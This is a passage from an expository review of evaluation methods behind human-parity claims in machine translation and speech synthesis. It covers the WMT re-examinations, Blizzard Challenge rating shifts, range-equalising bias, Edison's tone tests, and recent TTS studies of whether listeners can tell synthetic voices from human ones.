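Context makes translation errors much easier to see, but a careful bilingual rater could have caught some of them, including the python error, from the Chinese alone. The same translated sentence also places the festival in July, although the Chinese gives no month.

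### Translated sources, expert judges and a second translator

Antonio Toral and three colleagues published the other re-examination in 2018. Two of the four later worked with Läubli and colleagues on a 2020 paper that combines both sets of experiments and adds new ones.

Toral's group pointed out that half of the 2,001 test sentences came from English news that someone had translated into Chinese. The machine and the professional translator were both translating these sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In samples of equal length, the vocabulary of the original Chinese was about 13% more varied than that of the translated Chinese.

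For each sentence, five judges ranked the professional translation, Microsoft's output and Google's output. They could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. Two were professional translators and three were Chinese researchers in language technology. The team converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better, using TrueSkill, a method for rating players from their game results.

| Original language | Judges | Human | Microsoft | Google |
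|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| Chinese | Two translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Chinese | Three researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

The human translations scored significantly higher than the machine's on text originally written in Chinese and in the professional translators' judgments, but not in the researchers' judgments alone. On text originally written in English, the machine scored slightly higher, but not significantly. Every group ranked Microsoft's system far above Google's, so the non-experts could see the improvement, but they were less able to see how the new system still differed from a professional translator. Only two of the judges were experts, so the comparison between experts and non-experts is suggestive at best.

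Läubli and colleagues then counted errors. A bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences in context without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the professional's. The machine's translations had more wrong words and more wrong names, and 17 of its sentences had words in the wrong order, compared with one of the professional's.

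Microsoft found errors in at most about 26% of its system's sentences, while the 2020 checker found them in 79%. The samples differed, and the 2020 checker used an extra category for errors of context, but most of the difference probably comes from how strict the checkers were. The 2020 checker also found errors in more than half of the professional translator's sentences. An error count for a machine therefore means little unless the same person has also checked a human translation, which the Microsoft team had not done.

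Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second professional translation from another company, which had a native speaker polish the English. The polishing seems to have removed content. The second translation was missing words that carried meaning in 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first professional translation. When professional translators judged whole articles for meaning, they preferred the first professional translation to the second by 64% to 27%, a wider margin than its 52% to 37% over the machine. The second translation had no significant advantage over the machine in meaning, though its English was preferred by a wide margin.

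So the human standard is a range, and a system can match one professional translator's accuracy while falling clearly short of another's. Someone who wants to announce or deny parity can greatly influence the result by choosing the translator used for comparison.

### A test built for weaker systems

The re-examinations show that the 2018 test was too easy, but they don't show that novelty influenced anyone's judgment. The raters saw unlabelled translations, so they could not have favoured the new system for being new. They might still have rated it generously because the pool also contained much weaker translations, and Hassan and colleagues warned that the mix of systems affects how good each one seems. But the professional translators in the 2018 re-examination compared only two versions, without any weaker ones, and they also found no significant difference in meaning when judging single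 sentences.

A better explanation is that researchers had designed the test for worse systems. When a system garbles most sentences, a crowd worker who looks at one sentence at a time can rank the system correctly, and it hardly matters if a name is translated inconsistently from one sentence to the next. The studies that justified using crowd workers dated from 2009 or used translations from 2012, before neural systems. They compared the workers with developers of translation software instead of professional translators. Neural systems then removed most of the errors that this kind of test detects well, and many of the remaining errors were ones it detects badly.

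This explanation predicts the same timing as the hypothesis about salient improvements, but it doesn't require the raters to have been impressed. Overrating appears just after a big improvement because that is when a system first becomes good enough to reach the limits of the test.

The researchers who interpreted the scores did know which system was new. Enthusiasm may have influenced their decision to call a non-significant difference parity, but they also commissioned better human translations and published the data that allowed others to challenge the claim. Other experts were cautious from the start. At WMT in 2018, raters scored an English-to-Czech system significantly above the human translation, but the organizers warned readers not to treat this as evidence of parity.

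They were right to be careful. In 2019 WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that raters then judged the human translation significantly better than the same Czech system's output. The texts were new, so raters were not judging the same output again, but the change of method is a much more likely explanation than a change in taste over a single year.

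*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied stricter tests to three claims from the 2019 competition. It rejected two but upheld parity for English to German. A larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), was less favourable to machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in output from the 2020 competition, in English to German and Chinese to English. They could still distinguish human translations from machine ones, and their scores agreed poorly with the competition's own ratings, which for Chinese to English came from crowd workers.

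### Machines against translators since 2022

Since then, machines have overtaken the human translations in many of WMT's tests. In some of these tests, experts label each error by type and severity, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), and score the human translation alongside the mach, ine translations. According to *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year it ranked second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while the two human translations for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which also rated output from 2024, likewise ranks machines above the human translation on accuracy, although the order of the systems changes with the rating method.

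The 2025 competition covered more languages and deliberately used difficult texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a human translation. For most pairs, raters marked errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The Korean pair and the Japanese-to-Chinese pair used MQM, which deducts points for errors.

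| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Human |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Human |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Human |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Neither |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Machine |
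| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Machine |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Machine |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Machine |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Machine |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Machine |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Machine |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Machine |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Machine |

A machine came first for Maasai, but the raters considered nearly everything in that language unusable, including the human translation.

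The choice of raters may still matter as it did in 2018. Professional translators or linguists rated five of the six language pairs in which the human translation won or tied, but only one of the nine that a machine won, English to Chinese. Bilingual crowd workers, or a university group that included students, rated the other eight. English to Czech and Czech to German each had a single rater. This pattern doesn't prove that the raters caused the difference, because the languages differ too. Icelandic and Estonian have far less text to train on than Russian or German.

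Expert raters sometimes put machines first. They did so in the 2024 results, and again when Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators rate the English-to-Japanese translations a second time. The human translation had beaten every machine in the competition, but in the new ratings Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.4 and the human translation 75.5 when raters saw one version at a time. The gap shrank to 83.2 against 81.3 when they saw three together. Two raters typically differed by 17 to 20 points on the same item, so neither ranking for Japanese is secure. Zouhar and colleagues also found that showing a translation beside stronger ones lowered its score, but only by about half a point on average.

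For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents for the WMT25 report. The researcher also credited passages that departed from the original wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. Gemini still came out clearly ahead overall because it made fewer errors.

Showing raters whole documents, the remedy of 2018, seems to make less difference now. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the resulting ranking of ten competitors was not distinct from the one produced by rating separate segments, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the top group with the human translation. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because segments at WMT25 averaged about 100 words, much more context than a lone sentence, and systems could translate a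 whole document at once. A system that translates consecutive sentences together is less likely to change a festival's name from one to the next.

Performance also varies with the kind of text. At WMT25, the best English-to-Chinese system scored 98.3 on fiction but 83.7 on speech, where participants worked from video clips or flawed automatic transcripts. The fiction score is misleading because the English text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site that the organizers had not selected for difficulty, and because marking errors doesn't measure whether a translation is a pleasure to read.

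Published novels give a different result. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare professional and machine translations of long excerpts from 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, about 68%, and found the machine translation's quality more uneven within a book. But they correctly identified the human version in only 17 of 30 attempts, barely better than chance. If the study had only asked them to identify the machine translation, it would have found parity and missed their clear preference. The readers also tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human, so beliefs about the source can also lead people to underrate machine translation.

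In 2026 the human side of the comparison has become harder to define. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs in this year's competition would have no human translation. Where reference translations exist, WMT explains, they are machine output that people have corrected or that a program has selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that this year's human evaluation covers 48 systems and more than 100,000 rated items. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) hints at how unaided translators compare. Its automatic scorer gives human-corrected machine output an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs, the best of any entry, and human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. However, the scorer may simply favor polished text.

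None of these recent results settles the original claim about Chinese-to-English news, because WMT25 did not include that direction and neither does the 2026 competition. Professional translators could still tell machine output from 2020 apart from human translation. By 2023 the human translation had fallen to 12th of 16 in WMT's expert ratings, but Kim and colleagues report errors in 87% of its segments, so the machines had outscored a poor translation. The claim is probably true of ordinary news now, several years after Microsoft made it, given how far systems have improved in other languages since 2023.

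## Old synthetic voices rated again years later

New judges evaluated Microsoft's 2018 translations within months of the claim, too soon for people's standards to have changed much. Synthetic speech allows a longer test because researchers have kept artificial voices from as far back as 2008, along with the scores listeners gave them when they were new.

### How the Blizzard Challenge scores a voice

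Most of these recordings come from the Blizzard Challenge, a yearly contest of speech synthesizers that began in 2005. Every team receives the same recordings of one speaker, so no team can win by picking a more pleasant speaker. Each team builds a voice from the recordings and has a limited time to synthesize the same test sentences. According to *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech*, the contest was meant to allow direct comparisons between systems that had not been possible before.

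*The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) describes a typical year. Nineteen teams took part, and those in the main English task worked from about 15 hours of recordings of a British man. The listeners were volunteers, speech experts and paid students, who sat in soundproof booths in Edinburgh. Listeners heard one sentence at a time and scored its naturalness from 1 ("completely unnatural") to 5 ("completely natural"). In each part of the test, a listener generally heard one sentence from every system, with recordings of the real speaker mixed in.

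The organizers already knew that a system's mean opinion score depended partly on which other systems were in the test. One team asked to withdraw after the listening test, but King and Karaiskos kept its results in the report under the name "ANON" because its presence had affected the other teams' scores. They explained that natural speech can fix the top of the scale, but only the other systems in the test calibrate the rest. They thought it might be safer to compare different years by how a system ranked against three older synthesizers that they included as benchmarks.

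### The voices of 2013 beside neural ones

In 2013, Simon King asked for volunteers to take that year's English test of speech synthesizers, promising "some really good ones" (Language Log, *2013 Blizzard Challenge*, 2013). Nine years later, Le Maguer, King and Harte played some of the best 2013 synthesizers to new listeners (*Back to the Future*, 2022). They chose the top 2013 system for each of the older techniques, such as joining snippets of recorded speech, and added four modern systems. Each modern system used one neural network to turn text into a description of the sound and another to turn that description into audio.

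*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* reports that three old systems scored one point lower on a scale from 1 to 5 than they had in 2013. They ranked in the same order as before, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Listeners rated the neural voices as more natural than the old systems but less natural than the human speaker.

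Listeners in 2013 gave the best voices generous scores, and later listeners, who had better voices to compare them with, did not. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the replay also left out the weaker 2013 entries and added four stronger systems. Either change could lower the old scores by itself. The lost difference between the old voices also fits that explanation. Listeners who had become more alert to flaws should have found the old voices at least as easy to rank, whereas listeners who needed the upper part of the scale for the neural voices had less room to separate the others.

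The same three researchers then published four more experiments in 2024 as "The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation". These repeated and extended the 2013 test to examine how the passage of time and the presence of weaker or stronger systems affect scores. ADAPT's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), a summary from the research centre where two of them worked, reports that both weaker and stronger systems affected scores. It does not mention any effect of the passage of time or give the size of the other effects.

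Repeats of other tests suggest that a change of a full point is not just noise. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated 113 of Google's listening tests, some of which scored a single system while others compared two directly. Each repeat came within about a year of the original and used the same questions and the same sentences, typically about 1,000 of them. The mean opinion scores changed by 0.015 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. So scores are stable over a short period when the test stays the same. The single-system tests also had no other voices that could push a score up or down.

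### 187 systems in one test

Cooper and Yamagishi tested a much wider range of systems in 2021. The 187 systems came from Blizzard contests, the Voice Conversion Challenge (in which programs make one person's recorded speech sound like another's), and ESPnet, an open-source toolkit for building neural voices. Each of the 304 listeners rated one sample from every system.

The table compares the new scores with the original ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the systems kept the same order. The typical shift is the root mean square of the changes in score, an average that gives extra weight to large changes.

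| Original test | Rank correlation | Typical shift in points | New score of the best synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard 2008 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 3.63 |
| Blizzard 2009 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 3.87 |
| Blizzard 2010 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 4.27 |
| Blizzard 2011 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.12 |
| Blizzard 2013 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 4.01 |
| Blizzard 2016 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 3.63 |
| Voice Conversion 2016 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 2.86 |
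| Voice Conversion 2018 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 3.55 |
| Voice Conversion 2020 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 3.88 |
| ESPnet | 0.98 | 0.09 | 4.33 |

The ordinary correlations between old and new scores are just as strong, from 0.91 to 0.99. People who had never heard of these contests put the systems in nearly the same order as the first listeners had, in some cases more than a decade later. Comparative judgements of synthetic speech are therefore stable over time, although the absolute scores moved by up to about three quarters of a point.

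But the shifts don't consistently grow with the age of the recordings. Ratings of the 2008 voices shifted less than those of the 2011 voices, and less than half as much as those of the 2018 voice-conversion systems. The 2008 ratings should have shifted most if each year of better technology made old voices sound worse. The two newest sets did shift least, so age may play some part. The typical shift also measures only the size of a change, not its direction, but Camp and colleagues, reviewing earlier repeats of Blizzard tests, report that old systems tend to score lower today.

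Differences in the wording of the question may explain some of the shift. Blizzard listeners rated how natural a voice was, while Cooper and Yamagishi's chose between "very bad" and "very good". Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed recent papers and found that recordings of real people score higher on average when researchers ask about quality than about naturalness. Most of the papers didn't report their instructions or the labels on their scale, so readers often can't tell what listeners were asked to rate.

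A synthesizer from 2010, known only as system M, fits the hypothesis poorly. It scored 4.27, among the five best synthetic voices, and the other four were all from ESPnet. The five didn't differ significantly from one another, and M didn't differ significantly from the human speaker of its own year. If better technology always made earlier voices sound crude, M should have scored clearly below the neural voices in 2021.

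The 2010 system may have scored well partly because listeners liked its speaker. The best Blizzard voice of 2016 scored significantly lower than the best of 2013, which Cooper and Yamagishi attribute to the different recordings the teams had to use. Listeners preferred professional speakers to amateurs. They also gave the same man a higher score for his 2009 recordings than for his 2008 ones, apparently because the sound quality was better. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore also adjusted for each listener's preferences and measured how far every system was from the human speaker in the same contest. By this measure, the best systems came closer to human speech year by year, but the 2010 system was still ahead of the trend, so a pleasant speaker doesn't fully explain its success.

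The test was also poorly suited to comparing good voices with one another. It included 73 voice-conversion systems, among them the five worst-rated systems, and any decent voice sounds good next to those. The 187 systems in the test form 17,391 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons makes it hard for any one difference to count as statistically significant.

The listeners were native speakers of Japanese rating English speech. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Japanese and English listeners' ratings correlated very strongly in the 2020 voice-conversion contest. This suggests that the order of the systems is reliable, but it is weaker evidence about how far a voice is from a human one, because someone listening to a foreign language may miss a misplaced stress or an odd intonation that a native speaker would notice at once.

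### How the same recording can score 4.2 and 3.2

Range-equalising bias, the tendency of raters to use the whole scale whatever they are rating, can produce a fall of a full point by itself. Suppose that listeners judge a voice only by its flaws, and that they always give the human speaker, who has none, a 5 and the worst voice in the test a 1. Everything else falls in between:

*score = 5 − 4 × (flaws in this voice ÷ flaws in the worst voice)*

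In a test where the worst voice has 45 flaws a minute, a recording with 9 flaws a minute scores 5 − 4 × 9/45 = 4.2. If the poorest voices are removed, so that the worst one left has 20 flaws a minute, the same recording scores 5 − 4 × 9/20 = 3.2, even though listeners notice the same nine flaws both times.

Real listeners also stretch the scale, though less completely. In Cooper and Yamagishi's 2023 study of the bias, 200 native English speakers rated the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 of the 187 systems. In the original test, nobody had given a 1 to any sample from the top 11, but many samples received a 1 when listeners heard only those 11. High scores were still more common than low ones, so the listeners kept some sense of absolute quality even without hearing the bad voices.

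The best voice of the 2011 contest fell furthest. It had scored 4.12 in the test of 187 systems, but scored about 3.23 in the test of 23 and 2.84 in the test of 11. The first drop may be partly due to the change from Japanese to English listeners, but the further drop of 0.39 can't be, because both of the smaller tests used native English speakers. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the voice's original rank was unreliable, which would make it an extreme case. But other voices also lost more than a point in the tests of 93 and 46 systems.

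Meanwhile, a professional audiobook reader's score rose by 0.15 in one of the new tests, so the gap between a machine and a human speaker can widen considerably without any time passing.

The smaller test of only the 11 best systems, which included the surprising 2010 voice, found significant differences in 25 of the 55 pairs, while the original 2021 test had found only two. Some of the increase may come from a milder statistical correction, but the 2021 test clearly missed differences that people could hear, so its near-tie is poor evidence that the 2010 synthesizer matched the neural ones.

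The 2024 experiments found that adding stronger systems changes the other scores. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this, because the human speaker already occupies the top of the scale. According to range-frequency theory, a fuller account from psychology, raters stretch the scale to fit the range but also try to use its different parts about equally often. Four excellent new voices will then take up many of the 4s and 5s and push older ones down, even if the best and worst items stay the same.

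Weak systems can have the opposite effect and hide the gap between a brand-new voice and a human recording. *MuLanTTS* (2023), a report on Microsoft's entry in the French task of the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, gives mean opinion scores of 4.3 for the system and 4.4 for the human recording, a gap of only 2.5% of the scale. The organizers also ran a test based on MUSHRA, in which listeners compare several versions of a sentence with the real recording. On its scale from 0 to 1, Microsoft's voice scored 0.75 and the recording 0.94, a gap of 19% of the scale.

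*The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), a rival team's report, attributes the compressed scores of the best entries in the first test to two very weak baseline systems. The second test included only the best three or four systems. Both tests belonged to the same contest, so changing taste can't explain why one gap was nearly eight times as large as the other. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues (2025) conclude from recent results of this kind that ratings of isolated sentences no longer separate the best synthetic speech from recordings, but that finer comparisons still reveal its weaknesses.

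### Sharper ears or harsher marks

A voice's score can fall because people now hear flaws that earlier listeners missed, or because they hear the same flaws and mark the voice down more for them. A listener who gave a 2013 voice a 4 may have heard its flaws and meant that it was very good for a computer. Steve Newman's admiration for the torchlit adventurer at SIGGRAPH is ambiguous in the same way.

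The evidence favors harsher marking as the main cause. Changing the other voices in a test can shift a voice's score by as much as scores shifted between the 2013 contest and its replay nine years later, and the order of the old systems hardly changes. There may still be a smaller change in how the voices sound to listeners. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, list range-equalising bias and changing expectations as separate problems, and say that what counts as "excellent" changes as people hear better systems. But their evidence for changing expectations is the 2022 replay, which changed the selection of voices as well as the date.

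Context may also affect perception itself. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes an experiment in which people judged how similar colors were without having to name them. One group saw colors split evenly between two categories, while the other saw 90% from a single category. The difference in mix changed how similar people found the colors, so the effect was not limited to the labels they chose. Voices may not work the same way, but the result makes it harder to dismiss every shift in ratings as a change in labelling.

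One remedy is to keep the comparison fixed. Lechler and Balić have listeners score one system at a time beside a clean recording and a deliberately poor one, called the anchor, and recommend the method for tracking quality over long periods. They tested it on codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission. The scores were usually close to those from a full side-by-side test, and they separated good codecs better than ordinary five-point ratings did. The codecs' scores fell when a better-sounding anchor was used, so a researcher comparing scores across years would have to keep the same anchor. Cooper and colleagues note that synthetic speech has no anchors yet.

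Even with a fixed anchor, listeners still compare a voice with others they remember. Someone who talks to a neural assistant every day may give an old voice a 3 without hearing anything new in it. Researchers could test what people can hear with a forced choice between an old synthetic voice and a human recording of the same sentence, which doesn't depend on how listeners use a rating scale. Direct comparisons also give more repeatable results. When Camp and colleagues reran tests of pairs of systems, the results of direct comparisons correlated at 0.975 with the originals, while differences between separate mean opinion scores correlated at 0.835.

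The experiment would need two groups of listeners, assigned at random. For a few weeks, one group would hear modern neural voices and the other would hear voices of the 2013 kind. Both would then rate the old voices from 1 to 5 and try to pick out the human in pairs of one human and one old synthetic voice. If the group used to modern voices gave lower ratings but picked out the human no more often, exposure would have changed only how they rated the voices. If they also picked out the human more often, they would be hearing something the others missed. The old voices would have to be good enough to fool people some of the time, because listeners who are right on every pair can't improve.

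A weakness of this design is that almost everyone today has already heard neural voices, but existing ratings could partly make up for this. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, reports that programs that predict listeners' ratings cope better with range-equalising bias when they treat the scores as preferences between pairs. Researchers could similarly count how often each listener in 2013 scored the human above the best machine, then do the same for new listeners. Ties would be a problem, since a listener who gives both a 4 may still have heard a difference.

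The 2009 contest may have left better material. In one section, listeners heard two samples, usually from different systems, and said whether they were similar or different in naturalness. The real speaker was among the voices. If new listeners called the best machine and the human "different" more often than the 2009 listeners did, that would suggest sharper hearing, unless they were simply readier to call any pair "different". Some of the 2009 pairs came from the same system, and comparing the two groups' answers on those pairs would show whether they were.

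## Claims that machine speech equals the human voice

People claimed that a machine could match the human voice long before computers could speak. From 1915 to 1925, Thomas Edison's company held recitals called tone tests, in which singers performed beside a phonograph playing their own records. The company advertised that nobody in the audience could tell the singer from the record. A phonograph only repeats what a person once sang, so its task was easier than a speech synthesizer's, but the recitals raised the same question of how to test such a claim fairly.

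### Edison's tone tests

Anna Case, a soprano, first sang along with one of her records in a phonograph shop in Des Moines, Iowa, and the local dealers saw that the stunt could sell machines well. *You Have To Hear It To Believe It* (Liskai, 2025) dates the first formal tone test to September 1915, in Montclair, New Jersey. *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity* (Thompson, 1995) reports that the company sponsored more than 4,000 tests by 1920. Admission was free, and the company's rules covered details from the respectability of the hall to a spare phonograph. The singer stood next to the machine and sang with her record, pausing at times while the record played on. For the finale, the lights went out, the singer crept off the stage, and the lights came back on to show the phonograph playing alone.

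Singers in the tone tests helped the phonograph pass by imitating its sound. Case gave the best-known test, at Carnegie Hall in New York in March 1920. In a 1972 interview, she said she could have drowned out the phonograph but gave her voice "the same quality as the machine" so that the audience couldn't tell the difference. McKee quotes the interview in *Is It Live or Is It Edison?*, an article for the Library of Congress, and cites the historian David Morton. According to Morton, Edison chose singers who could imitate their own records, allowed only instruments that recorded well, such as strings and the flute, and used records made specially for the tests.

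The tone tests compared the record with a singer who was imitating it, so even a listener who couldn't tell the two apart learned little about how close the record came to her usual singing. A fair test would have compared the record with her ordinary voice.

It is also uncertain how many listeners couldn't tell the singer from the recording. The illustrator James Montgomery Flagg (1920) wrote that he strained to hear the moment when Case left the stage, felt sure he had caught it, and then thought she had come back. But he was writing in an Edison advertisement, at the company's request. The newspapers are not much more reliable. Several Pittsburgh papers described a 1919 tone test in almost identical words, and Thompson found the same copy in Stanwood, Washington, two years later. The Stanwood editor apparently forgot to adapt the company's text, since the printed article says the singer's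 voice came from "the rear of the auditorium (or behind the scenes)".

Critics who wrote their own reviews varied more in their judgments. In 1915 a Boston reviewer found it hard to tell the voice from the record without watching the singer's lips, but noticed that she was adjusting her volume to match it. A New York reviewer of Case's 1920 recital called the phonograph's sound lifelike but thought her tone had "a little the best of the argument", apparently hearing a difference that Case was trying to hide.

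Thompson leaves open whether the tests fooled most people. She doesn't think imitation alone explains their success, because Edison's discs sounded far better than any earlier recordings. McKee cites the writer Greg Milner, who suggests that people today recognize recorded sound so easily because they have heard it all their lives, unlike audiences in 1915. Nobody counted right and wrong answers, so we don't know what share of listeners were fooled.

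The wider history of the phonograph looks more like what Steve Newman remembers from SIGGRAPH. Soon after inventing the machine in 1877, Edison called its sound reproduction "practically perfected", by which he meant that listeners could understand every word. Men who toured New York's hotels in the 1890s to hear coin-operated phonographs could hardly believe that such a realistic voice came from wax and iron. At a concert for Edison's new discs in 1914, someone played an old Edison cylinder and the audience burst out laughing. However, the people who laughed were not the ones who had praised the earlier machines, and that praise is as ambiguous as Newman's.

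### Tacotron 2 and the professional speaker

A century after the tone tests, similar claims came with numerical scores. In December 2017, Google researchers presented Tacotron 2, a neural speech synthesizer. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) report in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* that it earned a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.53, against 4.58 for professional recordings.

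The recordings were of one woman, a professional speaker, and the system had learned her voice from almost 25 hours of her speech. The test used 100 sentences that she had also recorded. At least eight paid online raters scored each clip, hearing one clip at a time. An older Google system that joined snippets of recorded speech scored 4.17 in the same comparison, so raters clearly noticed a large improvement.

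The paper also describes a stricter test, in which raters directly compared the synthetic and human versions of each sentence on a scale from −3 (the machine is much worse) to 3 (much better). The average was −0.27, with a margin of error of 0.155, a small but statistically significant preference for the human. In their comments, raters mostly attributed this preference to occasional mispronunciations. In a separate check of 100 sentences, the researchers judged that 23 had unnatural rhythm, pitch or emphasis.

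Listeners could hear the difference in 2017, and Shen and colleagues said so. But in the abstract they reported only the near-tie in MOS, so anyone who read no further would have overrated the system without hearing it.

### NaturalSpeech and a definition of human level

In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) tried to make the claim precise by defining human level as no significant difference from human recordings. Another Microsoft team had defined human level the same way for translation in 2018, but its test was weaker. Tan and colleagues required native speakers to compare the synthetic and human versions side by side, because mean opinion score (MOS) ratings of single clips are too insensitive.

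In their own tests, an earlier system called VITS scored 4.49 for MOS and the human recordings scored 4.52, a difference that was not significant. On that test alone, VITS would have counted as human-level. But when judges compared VITS directly with the recordings, they rated it 0.19 points lower on a scale from −3 to 3, a highly significant difference.

Twenty judges compared NaturalSpeech with the human recording for each of 50 sentences from LJSpeech, a widely used collection of one English speaker's recordings. The average difference in ratings was −0.01. The test had been sensitive enough to detect a gap between VITS and human recordings, so any remaining gap for NaturalSpeech on these sentences was probably small.

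Some of the human recordings had odd rises and falls in rhythm, and the judges left those out. With those recordings included, the machine scored 0.09 points higher than the human. Tan and colleagues limited their claim to this one collection and left expressive voices, long audiobooks and singing to future work.

### VALL-E 2 and voices copied from a few seconds of speech

Tacotron 2 and NaturalSpeech each learned a single voice from about a day of recordings. Voice cloning is harder because the program has to imitate a new speaker from a sample that may last only three seconds. Two papers claimed to have succeeded "for the first time" within months of each other in 2024. *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024) reported human-level quality on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings by many people, although its clones scored 0.08 points below the recordings. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,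 2024) then reported human parity on both LibriSpeech and VCTK, a collection of short readings in many accents.

Chen and colleagues had 20 native speakers of American English judge clones of 40 LibriSpeech sentences, typically four to ten seconds long, and 60 VCTK sentences. Within each set, every sentence was in a different speaker's voice. The listeners rated how natural each clone sounded beside the real recording and how closely it resembled the voice sample. The clones scored 0.03 points higher than the real recordings for naturalness on LibriSpeech and between 0.08 and 0.22 points higher on VCTK, depending on the version of the system and the length of the sample. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences.

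Two details suggest the real recordings were easy to beat. On VCTK, the previous version of VALL-E, which nobody had said equaled human speech, also scored slightly higher than the real speakers for naturalness. And on LibriSpeech, listeners gave the clone 4.61 out of 5 for resemblance to the sample, but gave another genuine recording of the same person only 4.13. A speaker's voice and surroundings change from one recording to the next, whereas the program copies whatever is in the sample, including the sound of the room. The resemblance score therefore measures how well a program copies a sample, which isn't quite the same as sounding like the person. When the VCTK sample lasted ten seconds, the clones scored at most 4.26 for resemblance, clearly below the 4.74 for genuine recordings.

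The result was still an achievement for short sentences read aloud. Chen and colleagues say that their claim rests solely on these two collections, but their title describes the programs as "human parity" synthesizers without mentioning that limit.

### Preferred to a person and still recognized

Listeners in these tests did not have to say whether they were hearing a person. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The State Of TTS* by playing single clips to 135 native speakers of American English, who had to label each one human or machine. A perfect imitation should pass as human as often as real recordings do, which in this study was between 71% and 78% of the time.

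The paper on StyleTTS2, a freely available system, had claimed that it scored 0.28 points higher than the human recordings on LJSpeech. Listeners judged its speech to be human in 61% of trials on the same collection, compared with 78% for the recordings, even though the system had been trained on that speaker's voice. Across three popular collections, it averaged 51%, compared with 74% for real people.

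Varadhan and colleagues then had seven systems clone the voices of two professional actors speaking in a natural, conversational style. They measured the fooling rate and collected quality ratings from 0 to 100 using MUSHRA, the side-by-side method that the Blizzard organizers had adapted.

| Source of the speech | Type | Taken for human | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | Commercial | 71.5% | 85.4 |
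| Real recordings | Human | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| ElevenLabs | Commercial | 69.9% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS | Open | 50.3% | 70.8 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Open | 44.6% | 68.2 |
| XTTS | Open | 41.8% | 76.6 |
| StyleTTS2 | Open | 38.6% | 71.2 |
| VoiceCraft | Open | 30.5% | 49.0 |

The fooling rates have a margin of error of a little over four points, so the two commercial systems were level with the actors. The open systems fooled raters far less often. Raters gave XTTS a higher quality score than the actors but usually recognized it as a machine.

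This can happen because the two tests measure different things. A clip can be clear and pleasant and still have a faint electronic sound that reveals it as synthetic. In a follow-up, 15 listeners flagged a "digital" voice quality in 36% of cases for the open systems, 9% for the commercial ones and 7% for the real recordings. Such a flaw may barely lower a voice's quality rating. Cooper and colleagues warn that even "naturalness" is too vague unless researchers and listeners agree on what it means.

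Averages can also hide differences that listeners hear. Suppose a listener compares 100 pairs of clips. The listener prefers the machine by one point in 50 pairs, because the human reader sounds bored, and the human by one point in the other 50, because the machine stresses the wrong word. The average difference is zero, which looks like parity, but the listener may know which clip is the machine's in all 100 pairs.

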